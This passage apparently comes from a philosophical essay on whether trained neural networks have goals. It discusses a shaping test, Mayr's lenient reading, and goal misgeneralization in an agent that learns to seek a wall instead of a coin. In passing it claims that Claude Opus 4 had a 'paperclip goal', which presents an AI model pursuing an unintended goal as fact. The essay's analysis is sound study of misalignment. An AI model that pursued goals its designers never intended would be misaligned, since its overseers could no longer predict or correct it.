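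The shaping test supports a weaker expectation, that a network in a new situation will pursue something that went with reward in training, whether or not its designers intended it. If the value of reaching an end shaped the weights, then reaching that end must have contributed to reward or at least accompanied it. The lenient reading of Mayr does not justify even this expectation, because it allows a program to have any origin. Claude Opus 4's paperclip goal, for example, had probably never earned the model any reward.

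A more specific prediction needs facts about the training. If the coin often appeared away from the wall, one can reasonably expect the agent to look for the coin. If the two were always together, someone has to separate them and watch what the agent does, much as Wright proposed to do with plankton and lamps. For a language model that millions of people use, nobody can list in advance everything that always occurred together in training but might later occur separately.
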